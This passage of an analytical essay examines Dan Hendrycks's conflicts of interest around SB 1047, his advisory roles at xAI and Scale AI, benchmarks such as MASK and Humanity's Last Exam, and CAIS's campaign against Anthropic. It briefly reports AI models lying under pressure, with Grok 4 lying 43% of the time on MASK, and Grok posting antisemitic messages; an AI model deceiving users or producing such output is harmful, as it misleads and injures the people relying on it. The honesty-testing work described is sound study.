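The July text left considerable room for this because it told auditors to follow best practices in a field that had few established ones. The final version gave the state more control. According to the California Legislature, the Government Operations Agency would have issued binding audit rules by 2027, after hearing from academics, industry and open-source developers. The rules would have had to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies and be approved by the Board of Frontier Models. Hendrycks, like any expert, could have tried to persuade these officials,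 but he would not have controlled the rules. The Attorney General, not Gray Swan, would have controlled their enforcement.

The bill also barred members of its regulatory board from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, or holding an incompatible occupation, "whether gainful or not". The drafters evidently thought that an unpaid role could compromise someone's judgment. It is reasonable to expect less of an advocate like Hendrycks than of a regulator, but his unpaid post still gave him a reason to want Gray Swan to succeed, and people who heard him speak about AI testing needed to know about the post.

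### The Open Philanthropy grants

Gorrell also pointed to the roughly $10 million that CAIS had received from Open Philanthropy. This is a different kind of complaint, because a grant doesn't become more valuable when a bill passes. The worry is that a nonprofit relying heavily on one funder may avoid positions the funder dislikes, and that legislators may mistake the views of one movement for independent expertise.

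Hendrycks's replies in the article and Gray Swan's statement addressed the company, not the grants. He has elsewhere denied being an advocate of effective altruism, although he credits a programme linked to the movement with steering him towards AI safety. That denial doesn't remove the financial dependence. But the grants are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy decided what CAIS said, since funders usually choose groups that already agree with them.

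Gorrell could have put more emphasis on the source of the money. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to build a covered model. But it isn't clear whether that would have led CAIS to support or oppose the bill, because the bill would also have imposed costs on Anthropic.

### The opponents' own interests

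The bill's supporters replied that its opponents had stakes of their own. Their best example was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would badly damage open-source AI, and Pelosi and a letter from members of Congress cited her. Alexander quoted another writer who pointed out that neither Fortune nor the politicians had mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up. One of its investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned fiercely against the bill.

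Li's case is a lot like Hendrycks's. Both were respected researchers who argued in public about a bill that could affect companies they had founded, and much of their audience probably didn't know about those companies. Li's financial interest in the bill may have been less direct, since her start-up was not an obvious candidate for a $100 million training run, but readers of her article should still have known about it.

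Alexander's other suggestions had less support. He wondered whether Pelosi's investments in AI companies had influenced her, or whether she wanted to damage Wiener as a possible rival to her daughter, but he described these ideas as conspiratorial. He also named Ron Conway, a technology investor and major donor to Newsom who apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander conceded that Conway had no more invested in AI than many others and might have opposed the bill on principle.

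Pirate Wires had a connection to the industry too. Its founder, Mike Solana, was an executive at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, which had invested in OpenAI. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 the month after Gorrell's article appeared. The article did not mention Solana's connection to the company. There is no sign that this connection influenced Gorrell, and readers could check his claims about the audits against the text of the bill. Still, it would have been fairer to disclose it in an article about someone else's undisclosed interests. Neither Solana's job nor Li's start-up affects whether Hendrycks should have kept his shares while he campaigned for the bill.

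## What Hendrycks did as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI, and why he stopped

When Hendrycks agreed to give up his Gray Swan shares, he was already advising xAI, and he soon began advising Scale AI too. xAI paid him $1 a year from July 2023 and Scale AI paid him $12 a year from November 2024, so salary was not a plausible motive. He held no equity in either company. It is harder to tell whether he could change anything at these companies and what they gained from having his name.

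### How he came to advise them

xAI develops Grok, a chatbot built into Musk's social network X. In 2021, as a doctoral student, Hendrycks had predicted on an online forum that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. When reports of a new Musk company appeared, he emailed Igor Babuschkin, one of its senior staff, to ask how it would approach safety. The recruitment grew out of that email, according to Time, and he met Musk only late in the process. He brought up competitive pressure at their first meeting, where he says Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

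In July 2023, Peters and Roth reported Hendrycks's appointment as an xAI adviser in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. He kept his job at CAIS, and in 2025 SCAI said he held the xAI role independently.

People label or write much of the data that Scale AI supplies. Investors valued the company at about $14 billion when Hendrycks joined. It also worked for the US Defense Department, which is notable given his view that a military AI race was the most dangerous kind. He told Goldman that he and Scale had already spent a year working together on research and on testing models, so the post seems to have formalised an existing relationship. He joked that it paid 12 times as much as xAI. (Some biographies, including a copy of Wikipedia's article on him, wrongly give his Scale salary as one dollar.)

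### The work with Scale AI

The best-known product of the collaboration is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that CAIS and Scale released in January 2025. The leading models scored so high on MMLU, Hendrycks's earlier test, that it could no longer distinguish between them. CAIS and Scale asked specialists around the world for harder questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. They tested each question on several leading models, and human reviewers then considered the ones the models got wrong. The final version has 2,500 questions. At its release, the best models scored below 10%.

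This way of choosing questions favoured those with wrong official answers as well as hard ones, because a good model would "fail" both. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in July 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

Humanity's Last Exam measures models' capabilities rather than their safety. Its scores help people follow how fast AI is improving, but companies can also use them in advertising. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it promoted a score of about 44% for its strongest version. Hendrycks told the New York Times that Musk had helped to inspire the exam by complaining that MMLU's questions were only at undergraduate level.

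Two other joint projects were more about safety. WMDP, from 2024, measures knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. MASK, from 2025, tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It first establishes what the model believes with neutral questions, then gives the model a reason to lie, such as an instruction to defend a company's reputation.

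### What an adviser without power can change

Hendrycks had no known authority to delay a release at xAI or to order a test. He could recommend tests, supply them, and argue with Musk and the engineers. He could also threaten to resign in protest, and the threat was believable because he had no shares to lose. But his departure would probably have done xAI little harm.

Advice like this should work best when a company gives up little by following it. Suppose an adviser proposes a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about nerve agents. Engineers might build it in a few weeks, and hardly any customers would notice. Hendrycks's 2023 papers imply that a company would often accept such a filter but refuse to hold back a finished model while rivals released theirs.

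The filter could still prevent a disaster, which is the best argument for advising from inside. Musk also had unusual control over xAI, so persuading him might have been enough to change the company's policy. Hendrycks argued that xAI was likely to become a leading company whether or not he helped. If so, refusing the post would have avoided personal involvement without slowing the company down. The argument is weaker if his presence made it easier for xAI to recruit staff or reassure politicians, because then he was also helping it to compete.

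### xAI's record

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. He said it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the law would probably affect Musk's own business.

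Hendrycks may have helped Musk decide to support SB 1047, but Musk had enough reasons of his own. In his post endorsing the bill, Musk wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and he had been warning publicly about AI long before he met Hendrycks. He was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill. After the veto, Scott Alexander credited Musk's support to Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill and who had access to Musk, but this was a guess.

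xAI's risk framework, the document in which it sets out how it will test for and limit severe dangers, bears clearer signs of Hendrycks's work. The company was one of 16 that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a document. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May for a revised version, and published the final one that August. The framework uses both WMDP and MASK.

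xAI would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. On MASK, an honesty test that Hendrycks had helped to create, it would accept a model that lied less than half the time. A very dishonest model could meet that limit, and Grok 4 passed while lying 43% of the time. The two limits fit the idea that a company follows safety advice when doing so changes little for its business, since refusing weapons questions affects few customers while honesty affects the whole product. But making a model honest may be harder than making it refuse such questions, and nobody outside xAI knows what limits Hendrycks recommended.

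The launch of Grok 4 hurt xAI's reputation. On 8 July 2025, the day before the launch, the existing version of Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

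Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, contrary to what some critics thought. But xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not check this. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The delay mattered because a model card is meant to let people judge a model before they rely on it.

None of this shows how much influence Hendrycks had. Grok might have been worse without him, or the same. A good framework would also have been weak evidence of his influence, because Google and OpenAI published frameworks without him as an adviser, and from January 2026 SB 53 required large developers to publish them. To measure his effect, outsiders would need to know what he recommended, when, and how xAI responded. Advisers rarely publish this information, and companies have good reasons to keep some of it private.

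### Conflicts without money

Hendrycks took token pay from xAI to avoid conflicts of interest. This removed the most obvious conflict, since he could not get rich from xAI's success. But an adviser also gets access to a powerful founder and to unreleased work, and may lose it by criticising the company in public. Loyalty can also discourage an adviser from criticising the company, even if he never weighs what he might lose, because people tend to give colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

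xAI also benefited from the arrangement. When it launched, its website named Hendrycks as the team's adviser and mentioned that he directed CAIS, which had published its statement on extinction six weeks earlier. This let a company with no products and no safety record point to one of the best-known people in the field. His reply about Grok 4 also helped xAI, because it carried more weight coming from a safety researcher than it would have from a spokesman.

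His lobbying for SB 1047 complicated his role at xAI, because the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that already tested its models carefully would have had less to change, which suggests that the bill would have been harder on xAI. But xAI was trying to catch up, and anything that slowed the leaders could have helped it. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger. The bill wasn't an obvious favour to xAI, but legislators should have known that one of its main advocates advised a company it would bind. They could easily have found out, since his advisory role was public from the start, unlike his stake in Gray Swan.

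Scale AI, a data supplier, presented a different problem, because it sold its services to several of the companies that CAIS evaluated and criticised. Hendrycks also grew close to its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In March 2025 the two men and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt published a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. That June, seven months after Hendrycks joined Scale, the leading AI developer Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired Wang to lead its work on advanced AI.

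### The end of the posts

On 18 November 2026, Hendrycks spoke about AI at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the moderator said he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Hendrycks had written that month that he no longer advised AI companies, reportedly because they are too constrained to improve matters much. At the time, his profile listed xAI, Scale AI and Meta AI as past posts.

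It is unclear when the Meta role began or what it paid. Wang's move is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the role. Meta had opposed SB 1047, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, was one of the bill's fiercest critics.

Hendrycks's reason for leaving closely resembles his argument in 2023, before he joined, that good intentions inside a company would not survive competition. Three years of advising seem to have left him with the same view. That doesn't make the attempt foolish, since he had never promised it would work. "Too constrained" could be a complaint that xAI rejected his advice. It could also mean that xAI listened but competitive pressure kept it from following the advice, which would support his case for binding every company at once.

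He also had a practical reason to leave when he did. He was about to campaign publicly against one AI company, and it would have looked bad to do so while advising its competitors.

His departure did not end CAIS's links with those companies. In June 2026 it had appointed Devin Kim as its president, a new position that includes leading its research. Kim had been an early employee at xAI, where he led work on tools for the later stages of training Grok, and before that an engineer at Scale AI. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) presented this experience as a qualification, which is fair because few people in nonprofits have helped to build a leading model. The announcement did not mention whether Kim still held xAI shares, which would matter more than his having worked there.

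### The statement against Anthropic

Also on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The statement called on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

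The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who runs a group that wants to pause it. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They also reported that Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

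CAIS said in its announcement that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting the same ability to investors as an advantage. It also said that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Hendrycks reportedly also accused Anthropic of having nearly captured its watchdogs.

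The complaint about lobbying has some basis, since Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. But the company then said the amended bill was good on balance, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. Its record on legislation was better than that of Meta, which Hendrycks had also advised.

Anthropic had defended itself against a similar accusation that September, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. This doesn't fully answer CAIS's argument, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still speed up a race that it describes as dangerous.

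An obvious objection to the statement is that Hendrycks, its chief organiser, had advised Anthropic's competitors until that day. CAIS probably gathered some of the signatures while he was still advising them. Babuschkin, who had helped bring Hendrycks into xAI, also signed, and by then he ran his own AI company. Investors reading the statement just before the share sale had good reason to want to know this.

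The text partly explains why it singles out Anthropic. It says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The charge is therefore hypocrisy, and xAI's poor record doesn't refute it. But a campaign against hypocrisy alone spares companies that promise little and criticizes those that break or weaken their promises. In Hendrycks's own theory, the race is the main danger, and xAI was in it too.

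### The call for a pause

At the DealBook Summit, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He thought the November midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that this gave politicians room to discuss a pause openly.

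Under his proposal, companies could have kept selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks also made exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Developers would have used the time to make their models more reliable and secure, and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

This goes much further than SB 1047, which would have let a company train a model of any size if it planned for the risks and tested the model before release. But it follows more directly from his argument about competition, because it would stop every leading company at once.

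Max Hodak, a co-founder of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that inspectors could find and monitor. But the objection becomes more persuasive as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power for it to keep working, and so monitor ever smaller computers. A pause would also have to include China, or it would hold back only some of the competitors.
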